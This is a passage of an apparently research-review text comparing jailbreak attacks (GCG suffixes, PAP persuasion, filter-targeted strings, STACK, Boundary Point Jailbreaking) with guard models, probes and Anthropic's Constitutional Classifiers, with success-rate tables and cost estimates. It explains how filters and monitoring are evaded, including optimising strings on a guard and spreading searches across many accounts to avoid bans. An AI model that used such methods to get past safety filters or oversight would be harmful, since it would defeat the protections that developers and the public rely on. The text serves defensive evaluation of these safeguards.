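Adiletta and colleagues built DeltaGuard to detect their own Super Suffixes, which fool a main model and a guard model together. DeltaGuard measures the similarity between a model's internal state and the refusal direction at each token, from four tokens before the answer begins to four after. It then classifies the prompt using the three stored examples with the most similar series of measurements. A single measurement would not be enough, because a successful jailbreak and a harmless request can both show little sign of refusal. With Super Suffixes, the similarity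 tends to be slightly higher just before the answer and to drop once it begins.

The guard model Prompt Guard 2 gave malicious-code requests with Super Suffixes an average benign score of 93% to 96%, depending on the main model, while DeltaGuard gave them 0% to 7%. However, DeltaGuard's stored examples and the test prompts came from the same set of attacks, split 80 to 20. The comparison also covers only malicious requests, so it does not measure over-refusal. Adiletta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might add DeltaGuard's verdict to the joint search and evade it too.

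A similar detector, JBShield, has already failed such a test. It scores each prompt along two directions in the main model's internal state, one for harmful content and one for the changes that a jailbreak makes, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for GCG attacks modified to evade it. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), by two of DeltaGuard's authors, points out that an attacker needs to lower only one of the two scores.

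The paper tested three changes to GCG's loss on Llama 3-8B, using 100 HarmBench requests. Suppressing the refusal direction alone got only 6 harmful answers past JBShield, which still detected nearly all the prompts. Lowering the harmful-content score alone gave a success rate of 50.0%, and combining both aims gave 53.4%. These percentages count only the searches that produced a suffix, 94 and 88 respectively, so both versions succeeded on the same number of requests, 47. JBShield can also adjust the model's internal state to restore a safe answer, which reduced the best rate to 30.7%.

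The paper then proposes a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures similarity to the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. The detector compares them with the usual values for harmless requests and for plain harmful ones:

*M*(*x*) = min(*d*₊(*x*), *d*₋(*x*)).

Here *d*₊ is the distance from the harmless group and *d*₋ is the distance from the harmful group. Both are Mahalanobis distances, which account for how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to vary together. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets plain harmful requests through, on the assumption that the main model will refuse them.

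With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal prompts, RTV caught all 164 suffixes made to evade JBShield. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 81% of them. It did worse on fluent attacks it had no examples of, catching 72% of AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR prompts. JBShield caught 97% and 77% respectively, but it had used examples of each attack. The internal state that a PAIR prompt produces can resemble that of a harmless request, as its text does.

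The paper also tests RTV against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many iterations as the attack on JBShield. The attacker has to suppress refusal while imitating a harmless request, and in the tests these aims pulled the model's internal state in opposite directions. But the average search used 515 of the 600 iterations allowed, so a higher limit might raise the success rate. The attack also imitated only harmless requests, although RTV passes anything close to either harmless or harmful ones. Imitating a harmful request while still getting an answer may be harder, but the paper did not test this. All of these results come from one model.

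### Testing with adaptive attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for a particular defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

Each attack is a loop of proposing prompts, scoring them and using the best to guide the next round. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model rewrites the prompts, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

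| Kind of defence | Defence | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
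| Separate detector | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Success rates on a standard set of attacks were as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Circuit breakers show the same pattern. White-box GCG succeeded on 2.5% of HarmBench requests in the developers' test, but the reinforcement-learning attack later succeeded on all of them against the same defence.

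Of the twelve defences, only RPO and circuit breakers mainly target jailbreaks. The other ten address prompt injection, where the harmful instructions can look like part of an ordinary task. Instructions on building weapons may be easier for a filter to detect. The search used against the detectors also received their confidence scores, which a deployed system may hide. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, deliberately set no tight limit on computation, so their results show that an attack exists but not how much computation an ordinary attacker would need.

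"The Attacker Moves Second" found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommends methods that work with whole texts. Many of the prompts that beat the detectors contained no gibberish and no obvious attempt to override the user's instructions, so a detector could not flag them without also blocking many harmless texts. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case.

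A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones, especially if the developers used similar attacks to build it. Most safety benchmarks still use fixed sets, according to Jain, Hartmann and Li in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defender's replies and changes its approach. The attacker's first message succeeded in only 0% to 1% of cases, so a test limited to first messages would have rated the defenders almost perfect.

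An adaptive test can still be weak. JBShield's developers had also modified GCG to evade their detector, but the modified attack never succeeded, probably because it was too weak. Nasr and colleagues argue that even when a serious attempt to break a defence fails, this doesn't prove the defence is secure. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. They advise developers to spend time trying to break a new defence by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.

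## How the two kinds of attack fare against the same guard models

Comparisons of jailbreaks usually use GCG to represent token optimisation and PAP to represent persuasion. Most of the GCG strings in these comparisons were optimised on a main model to stop it from refusing. An attacker can instead optimise a string on the guard model to change its verdict, so a guard model that blocks the GCG strings may still fail against a string made for it.

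Adiletta and colleagues give the example of a request for spyware disguised as a document. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections, scored the plain request 99% benign. Adding a suffix that made the main model comply also made the attack detectable, and the benign score fell to 0.1%. A further suffix, optimised on both models, raised the score to 94%. Testing only the suffix made for the main model would therefore have greatly overestimated the detector.

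### GCG and PAP behind the same output filters

In the 2024 preprint of PRP, Mangaokar and colleagues ran GCG and PAP against the same guard models. They used two chat models, Llama 2-70B and Vicuna-33B, as guards and asked each whether an answer contained harmful content. The "share kept" in the table is the attack's success rate with the guard divided by its rate without the guard. The last column adds PRP's string, which is optimised with gradients on the guard and which the main model repeats at the start of its answer.

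| Main model | Output filter | Attack | No filter | With filter | Share kept | Filter string added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B | Llama 2-70B | GCG | 90% | 16% | 18% | 59% |
| Vicuna-33B | Llama 2-70B | PAP | 88% | 64% | 73% | 92% |
| Vicuna-33B | Vicuna-33B | GCG | 90% | 14% | 16% | 61% |
| Vicuna-33B | Vicuna-33B | PAP | 88% | 52% | 59% | 84% |
| Guanaco-13B | Llama 2-70B | GCG | 88% | 21% | 24% | 95% |
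| Guanaco-13B | Llama 2-70B | PAP | 84% | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Guanaco-13B | Vicuna-33B | GCG | 88% | 14% | 16% | 83% |
| Guanaco-13B | Vicuna-33B | PAP | 84% | 33% | 39% | 70% |

After filtering, PAP kept two to four times as large a share of its successes as GCG did. These filters checked only the answer, not the request that contained GCG's gibberish string, so the difference must come from the answers that the two attacks produced.

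In another experiment, Mangaokar and colleagues sent harmful requests, with no attack, to three models that lacked refusal training. The same two filters let through between 8% and 22% of the answers that had counted as successes without a filter, compared with 16% to 24% for GCG in the table. So the filters blocked answers obtained with GCG and other harmful answers at similar rates, as one would expect if the GCG string affects only the main model.

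PAP's answers may have been harder to recognise as harmful. GCG's target makes the model begin by agreeing to the request and restating it, which gives any filter a strong signal. PAP's persuasive messages often present the same request as research or prevention, and the answers tend to adopt that framing.

Some of PAP's answers may also have been harmless. Mangaokar and colleagues judged answers by keyword matching, so a general explanation of how fraud works could count as a jailbreak even though the filter was right to pass it. Results for plain requests to Vicuna-33B suggest that this happened. These requests weren't designed to fool the model or the filter, yet 17% counted as successes without a filter and 11% with Llama 2-70B as the filter. That means 65% of the successes passed the filter, close to PAP's 73%. A stricter judge would probably have narrowed the gap between PAP and GCG,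 but the table doesn't show by how much.

The two attacks also used different requests. GCG used 100 from AdvBench, and PAP used the set from Zeng and colleagues' own study. Dividing each attack's success rate with a filter by its rate without one partly corrects for this, but one set may still lead to more blatant answers than the other. The attacks can't be compared with Llama 2-70B as the main model, because GCG scored 0% there even without a filter. Its strings came from smaller Vicuna and Guanaco models and failed to transfer. PAP scored 66% on Llama 2-70B without a filter, and 56% and 44% behind the two filters.

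PAP's advantage also depended heavily on the filter. Mangaokar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini-Pro as filters, using the same question about harmful content for both. Across the three main models, between 55% and 76% of PAP's successes got past Gemini-Pro, but at most 14% got past GPT-3.5. They didn't measure how many harmless answers each filter blocked, so GPT-3.5 may have been better at recognising harm or may just have flagged more answers of any kind.

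Adding a string made for the filter changed the ranking. On Guanaco-13B, GCG then did better than PAP behind both filters. On Vicuna-33B, GCG recovered only to about 60%, while PAP returned to roughly its original level. GCG may have recovered less there because PRP places sample conversations before the request, and the search that produced the GCG suffix didn't include them, but that doesn't explain why GCG did so well on Guanaco-13B. GCG's poor results behind a filter are weak evidence about token optimisation in general, because another token search, aimed at the filter, largely reversed them.

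### Six filters at the same over-refusal rate

McKenzie and colleagues tested PAP more strictly before they built STACK, using their strict version of the StrongREJECT rubric and the same 15% over-refusal rate for every filter. Each guard model filtered both the inputs and outputs of the main model, Qwen3-14B.

They compared PAP with two other attacks that need no access to weights or scores:

- ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request, for example by misspelling sensitive words or translating parts of it, and then places the result inside an ordinary task such as completing a piece of code.
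- Best-of-N makes random changes to the spelling and capital letters until one version works.

PAP had 40 tries per request, ReNeLLM 200 and Best-of-N 1,000. The table gives success rates on StrongREJECT (SR) and on the weapons requests in ClearHarm (CH).

| Filter | PAP, SR | PAP, CH | ReNeLLM, SR | ReNeLLM, CH | Best-of-N, SR | Best-of-N, CH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% | 76% | 100% | 25% | 62% |
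| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% | 1% | 42% | 0% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% | 4% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 with worked examples | 33% | 1% | 20% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with worked examples | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAP was the strongest attack in most rows, even though it had the fewest tries. The two Llama Guard models stopped very little of it, even at these strict thresholds. Gemma 2, a general chat model, did best against every attack. ShieldGemma is built on the same base model with extra training for moderation, yet it let more through.

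Mangaokar and colleagues had found a similar result with the three models that lacked refusal training. Llama Guard, which Meta trained for moderation, let through about half of the answers that had counted as successes, while Llama 2-70B and Vicuna-33B let through at most 22% when prompted with a one-sentence question. McKenzie and colleagues' result is more convincing because their thresholds rule out the possibility that the chat models did better just by blocking more.

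A filter's result against one attack and one set of requests can be a poor guide to its result against others. WildGuard cut ReNeLLM's success rate from 76% to 4% on StrongREJECT but did not lower it on ClearHarm.

No attack in this table is a token search. McKenzie and colleagues left out white-box and adaptive attacks at this stage because those attacks would have needed changes to deal with the filters. Best-of-N resembles GCG in that it leaves the request in place and surrounds or fills it with odd text. It did badly, but its changes are random, so we can't infer from its result how a directed search would do. The same researchers then ran a search against the Gemma 2 filters and combined the strings with PAP, and the best result on ClearHarm rose from 0% to 71%.

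### Does persuasion gain most on dual-use requests?

Many harmful requests are dual-use, meaning the same information could serve a legitimate purpose. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that PAP works by exploiting this, using a persuasive message that makes the request look innocent and leads the model to write its answer in the style of responsible advice. ClearHarm's requests have no innocent use, so PAP should do worse on them, and its success rate did fall to almost nothing against the two filters with worked examples.

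If the explanation holds in general, PAP should keep a smaller share of its successes on ClearHarm than on StrongREJECT with every filter. The next table gives those shares, calculated from the success rates above.

| Filter | Share kept, StrongREJECT | Share kept, ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 88% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72% | 78% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 65% |
| ShieldGemma | 37% | 13% |
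| Qwen3 with worked examples | 51% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 with worked examples | 18% | 0% |

The prediction holds for three filters and fails for the other three, where the type of request made hardly any difference. It also fails without a filter, where PAP succeeded on 65% of StrongREJECT requests and 99% of ClearHarm requests. The other two attacks also did better on ClearHarm, so the increase probably comes from the requests or the judge and not from persuasion. In an appendix, McKenzie and colleagues write that attacks such as PAP and Best-of-N do much worse on ClearHarm, but in their own results both attacks did better on it without a filter and behind Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard.

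The instructions given to the filters may explain the split. McKenzie and colleagues told Qwen3 and Gemma 2 to ignore any context or intention that the user describes, and to judge only whether the information would help someone cause harm. The worked examples were a question about poisons presented as an academic exercise, with the verdict "yes", and a question about laboratory safety, with the verdict "no". The instructions therefore directly covered the kind of disguise that PAP uses. Once a filter ignores the disguise, a ClearHarm request has no innocent reading, but some StrongREJECT requests are still ambiguous.

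This would explain the results for the two filters with worked examples, but not for ShieldGemma, which had no such warning and still did better on ClearHarm. Real ambiguity can't be the main reason Llama Guard and WildGuard failed, since PAP got past them just as easily when there was none. They may depend more on how a text sounds.

The change in PAP's lead over ReNeLLM gives the explanation some more support. Against Llama Guard 3, the lead shrank from 46 percentage points on StrongREJECT to 35 on ClearHarm, and against WildGuard, PAP went from 37 points ahead to 36 behind. But both attacks did better on ClearHarm, and the lead shrank because ReNeLLM improved more. Because the two collections differ in too many other ways, a better test would use a single collection, have people rate each request for legitimate uses, and check whether PAP's success rises with the rating.

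### How well guard models detect GCG strings

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 defences on prompts from 27 datasets, including one of GCG attacks. According to Adiletta and colleagues' summary, guard models generally performed well against GCG. The benchmark contains no PAP messages, so it can't show whether guards do better against GCG strings than against PAP's persuasion.

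It also shows less about strings than the summary suggests. Zizzo and colleagues built the GCG set by attacking Vicuna-13B. For each of about 520 AdvBench requests, the search changed the suffix until Vicuna answered without a stock refusal phrase. The search didn't involve a guard model, so it didn't favour suffixes that a guard would miss. The harmful request also remains fully readable in front of the suffix, so a guard that flags the plain request may still flag the complete message, even if it can't recognise adversarial strings.

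The overall scores don't show how the two kinds of attack compare, because GCG messages make up only about 100 of the 1,844 harmful prompts in the main test. That explains why a perplexity filter, which works well against plain GCG, caught only 9.1% of the harmful prompts, a score it could have had even if it caught every GCG message.

The table shows five of the defences. Zizzo and colleagues trained the DeBERTa classifier, a small language model, on part of the datasets in the first group but on none of those in the second. The false-positive rates are derived from the published accuracy and recall.

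| Defence | Harmful prompts caught, first group | Harmful prompts caught, second group | Harmless prompts flagged, second group | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 91.0% | 2.9% | 0.02 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 5.2% | 0.95 s |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 2.2% | 0.14 s |
| SmoothLLM | 74.5% | 55.9% | 19.2% | 18 s |
| Perplexity filter | 9.1% | 0.3% | 14.6% | 0.08 s |

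The DeBERTa classifier needs about 0.4 GB of memory, compared with 16 GB for the two guard models, and it did nearly as well as Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, on data it had not seen. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either the public datasets cover jailbreaks well enough that a small classifier will do, or the larger models are better at handling new attacks but no public dataset is rich enough to prove it.

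For adversarial strings, the second possibility is a serious concern. The classifier had trained on GCG messages from the same search on Vicuna-13B, while the second group of datasets has no GCG set and its harmful prompts are mostly handwritten jailbreaks and plain harmful requests. The perplexity filter caught about one of those 376 prompts but flagged 14.6% of the harmless ones, so it did worse than chance on that group. Neither result shows how well any of these defences would detect a string optimised to fool that defence.

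### Tests with newer guard models

Comparisons from 2026 use more recent guards but often still take their GCG strings from a search on a main model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) includes GCG and PAP among its attacks, and Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 among its defences. Its GCG attack uses five suffixes meant to transfer between models. Zou and colleagues released two of them, and the other three come from searches on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2-7B. *SelfGrader* (2026), which tests defences that screen for jailbreaks, also takes its GCG suffixes from searches on a particular main model. These are reasonable ways to test a guard against attackers who reuse old strings, but a low success rate for GCG in such a test would not show that the guard resists token optimisation.

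*CourtGuard* (2026) compares the verdicts of guard models with the majority labels of human raters. It includes PAIR and TAP, a similar method that explores several revisions of a message at once. It doesn't include PAP.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3, accuracy | Llama Guard 4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47% | 76% |
| PAIR | 50% | 73% |
| TAP | 51% | 81% |
| "Adaptive attacks" | 94% | 50% |

Neither guard found GCG much easier or harder than PAIR. This seems to contradict Zizzo and colleagues, since 47% is worse than a coin toss. But accuracy counts mistaken flags as well as misses, and the F1 scores in *CourtGuard* make it possible to separate them. F1 can be written as

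F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *e*),

where *h* is the share of texts correctly flagged as harmful and *e* is the share of wrong verdicts. For Llama Guard 3 on GCG, F1 is 0.589 and *e* is 0.53, which gives an *h* of about 0.38. The guard was right about 47% of the texts in total, so it correctly passed only about 9%. The same calculation for Llama Guard 4 shows that it correctly passed about 41%, which means that the raters had labelled at least 41% of the texts harmless. Llama Guard 3 must therefore have flagged at least 32% of all the texts by mistake, and these make up more than half of its errors. Its main problem with GCG was over-flagging, not strings that slipped past it.

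A newer guard can do worse than the one it replaced on some attacks. On the set in the last row of the table, Llama Guard 4 missed half of the attacks, while its predecessor missed 6%.

*Red-TTT* (2026) uses a language model that continues to train while it attacks Llama 3-8B behind an input filter. Blocked messages counted as failures during training, so the attacker could learn to avoid the filter. The paper compares this attacker with the same kind of model that makes many attempts without the extra training.

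| Input filter | Many attempts, no training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 45.5% | 59.0% |

Even the untrained attacker kept 71% to 78% of its successes when a filter was added, although nobody had adapted it to the filters. Training raised the success rate by 13.0 percentage points without a filter and by 12.5 to 13.5 points with one. *Red-TTT* presents this as learned evasion that works on several families of guard. The gain could be just as steady if training had mainly made the attacker better at persuading Llama 3, so the numbers don't prove that the attacker learned much about the filters.

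These results fit McKenzie and colleagues' finding that the open guard models are very vulnerable to attacks that write new messages. The best recent evidence on strings made for a guard is still the test in *Claudini*, where a suffix from an agent-designed search got 80% of new weapons requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. Comparing that 80% with PAP's 84% against a main model behind Llama Guard 4 is risky, because PAP had 40 tries but also had to get a useful answer from the main model and past an output filter.

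### Access, cost, reuse and visibility

Success rates don't measure much of what matters to an attacker or a defender, so the next table compares the attacks in other respects. It has separate columns for strings aimed at the main model and strings aimed at the filter.

| | String optimised on the main model | String optimised on the filter | Persuasive rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Weights or scores of the main model, or of an open model from which the string may transfer | Weights, scores or verdicts of the filter, or of a substitute | Ordinary use of the system, and a language model to write the messages |
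| Cost of preparation | About 256,000 candidate strings in an original GCG search | About $30 on a substitute and $1,000 on the target system in the STACK tests | Little, if a rewording model or a few example rewordings exist |
| Messages per request | One for each string tried | One for each string tried, if the main model complies | Up to 40 in the STACK tests and 400 in the original PAP study |
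| Reuse | Often works on many requests, but transfers unevenly between models | Can work on many requests until the operator changes the filter | The techniques and the rewording model, but not the message |
| Visibility | Gibberish beside a readable request | Gibberish that the targeted filter passes, after a search that may set off many flags | Fluent text, but failed attempts may set off flags |

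Persuasion needs the least access, which matters most against a company that keeps its filter secret and hides which component blocked an attempt. But every new request needs new messages.

A reusable string for the filter costs more upfront, and whether it saves money depends on how many requests the attacker has. Adiletta and colleagues' strings, which each served a single request, cost between $0.23 and $2.12 on average. At those prices, a reusable pair of strings that costs $1,000 to find becomes cheaper after between 500 and 4,300 requests, and a pair that costs $30 after between 15 and 130. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since the two studies attacked different systems and STACK also needs PAP for the main model. But they suggest that a reusable pair is worth little to an attacker with a single question and a great deal to someone who wants to sell access to a jailbreak.

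The guard may also be the easier part of the system to fool. In Adiletta and colleagues' joint search, the guard model was usually fooled before the main model, which they attribute to its size. Even the smallest main model in their tests had more than 20 times as many parameters as Prompt Guard 2. Operators want small, fast filters because every message has to pass through them, but the small size may also make them easier to attack by search.

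The two kinds of attack complement each other, since persuasion works best on the main model and optimised strings work best on the filter. STACK uses both, but it keeps some of the drawbacks of each. It needs a search on the filter or a substitute, and it still sends many rewordings of each request. Even if the strings are reusable, a provider who looks for many similar messages from one account can still detect the attacker.

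## How deployed filter systems have held up

Most published attacks target filters that researchers built from open models. Commercial filters have had far more funding and testing, but companies publish little about how they work. Anthropic has described two generations of its system, Constitutional Classifiers, and how people broke each one.

### Filters trained from written rules

The first version, from January 2025, begins with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. The rules for chemistry allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data in five steps:

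1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that the first one wrote by mistake.
3. Programs vary the texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks.
4. A model invents further jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones.
5. The researchers add a large pool of harmless texts and train the filters on everything.

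To cover a new danger, the developer rewrites the rules and repeats the process, without waiting to collect real attacks. The rules about permitted content help limit over-refusal, because the developer uses them to generate harmless examples on the same subjects as the harmful ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter system, with prizes of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the contestants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The better-known figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the bottom of that range. No contestant got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and none got more than six when the judges required about the same detail.

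The paper's abstract reports this result alongside modest increases in refusals (0.38 percentage points) and computation (23.7%), but those figures come from a later set of filters, which covered chemical weapons. The prototype in the contest refused far more harmless requests. In automated tests, the system with the later filters refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without filters. The 2025 results therefore don't show that one system both kept these increases modest and withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

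### Exchange filters, probes and a second stage

The exchange filter in the 2026 version was harder to break than separate input and output filters but needed 50% more computation, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced that overhead by using two stages. A small filter checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger filter, which either blocks them or lets them through. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block the exchange, so the small filter can be oversensitive. It sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

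They then replaced the small filter with a linear probe, which multiplies the numbers in the main model's internal state by learned weights at each token and adds the results to get a logit. The main model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

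Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since half of the examples that contain it are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

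*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ),

where *z*ₜ is the probe's logit at token *t*, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If three positions have logits of −3, −1 and 2, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. The probe can therefore rate the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, provided that it reacts when the instructions begin. The averaging keeps one odd token from stopping a harmless answer.

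The probe and the external filter tend to make different mistakes, and together they stopped more jailbreaks than two external filters did. In the final design, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the external filter, and the system decides those cases using a weighted average of the two logits. Exchanges that the probe rates as safe enough never reach the external filter, so an attacker who could fool the probe alone would get past both.

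The table compares four designs and gives their computation relative to the older design. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight set questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model.

| Design | Test queries | Serious weaknesses | Attacks that answered all eight | Computation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
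| Exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two external filters in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then external filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well established, but the gain in security over the older design is less certain. If the final design had as many weaknesses per query as the oldest, 198,000 queries would uncover 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and prizes also changed between rounds. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design, and its one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

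The older design in this comparison already refused only 0.073% of traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported in 2025, so most of the fall in refusals probably came from retraining and new thresholds.

### What an attacker loses by getting through

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model's answers worse. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer reduced its accuracy to 32.3% and 49.0%.

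Such losses matter most to someone who needs many correct answers in a row and can't check them. In an invented example, a process has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, so all ten answers are right about 35% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers the accuracy to 60% per step, that chance falls to 0.6%. If it lowers the accuracy by only a twentieth, to 85.5%, the chance is still 21%. Defenders could therefore hope that a filter would do some good even when it failed, by forcing attackers to use jailbreaks that make the model less accurate.

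Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this hope at Anthropic. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks and compared each Claude model's accuracy with and without them. The loss is

(accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak,

so a fall from 80% to 76% is a loss of 5%. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

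The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, a small model, but 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting. Many of the jailbreaks encode the question in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding. GCG strings caused almost no loss on any of the models. They leave the question unchanged, and the model can apparently ignore the added string.

The researchers measured evasion by attaching each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests, having the main model respond, and passing each exchange to the latest version of Anthropic's deployed filter. The strongest attack was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the search method from Davies and colleagues that uses only a filter's verdicts. The table covers the three models that these filters protected.

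| Attack | Exchanges the filter let through | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
| Best handwritten prompt injection | 84% on two of the models | 10–14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most other jailbreaks | Near zero | From slight to severe |

Zhu and colleagues grouped the prefixes by how well they fooled the filter and found about the same loss in answer quality in every group. This makes sense if the prefix acts on the filter and has little effect on the main model.

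The evasion rate can overstate how often attacks succeed, because the filter might let through a refusal from the main model, and that exchange would count as evasion. The 92% figure also represents only 23 of 25 requests, so the true rate could be noticeably lower. The accuracy figures come from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that harmful ones would show the same losses. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Still, a developer can't rely on a filter to worsen the answers that an attacker gets after evading it.

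Persuasion may degrade the model's answers more. The 28 jailbreaks use fixed templates and ciphers, so none of them has a language model reword the request. Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues summarise found losses of over 90% for attacks such as PAIR, which rewrite the whole question, although that work used older models. Rewording can change the question itself as well as the reasons given for answering it.

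### Flags, bans and substitute filters

A filter checks one exchange at a time, but a provider can also look for patterns across many exchanges. A persuasive message that works the first time raises no flags, whereas the searches by Davies and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of queries and raised a very large number of flags.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary messages would receive 0.5 mistaken flags on average. If mistaken flags were independent, only about one such user in 6,000 would receive five or more. A rule that bans accounts after five flags would stop a search after about ten messages if the filter blocked half of them. It would also stop someone who sent 40 persuasive rewordings and had most of them blocked.

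Real flags aren't independent, though. A chemist or a security researcher may set off several in an afternoon of legitimate work. A strict filter can also weaken monitoring that relies on counting flags, because blocking more harmless requests makes the count less informative.

An attacker can spread a search over many accounts. To use invented figures, a search that set off 300,000 flags would need 3,000 accounts if the provider banned each one after 100 flags. That may be within reach of a large organisation. According to the news site Techzine, Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using tens of thousands of illicit accounts to copy Claude's abilities. However, the accounts in a search would all send similar messages. If the search tests thousands of prefixes on one harmful question, the provider can look for that repeated question across all accounts.

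Searching for attack strings on a substitute filter avoids most of these flags, but in STACK, strings found this way succeeded less than half as often as those found on the target system. A probe may make this method harder, because it reads the main model's internal state and outsiders don't have that model. Contests between human testers and filters don't measure that effect.

Using a finished string is also much harder to notice than the search that produced it. Zhu and colleagues got 135 prefixes from a single run, so an attacker could use a different one each time, and blocking one known string would help a provider little. Monitoring is therefore most useful while the search is under way. A provider that later learns of a string can still check its records for people who used it. Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls among its safeguards, alongside the filters and refusal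 training.

### What it costs to break a commercial model

FAR.AI's leaderboard compares companies under the same conditions. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps to fill. The others add something to the request, such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a follow-up question.

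More than 100 million combinations are possible. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. They tried each of these 1,500 on a few requests per domain and ran only the promising ones on the full set of requests. The table shows the results for July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
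|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

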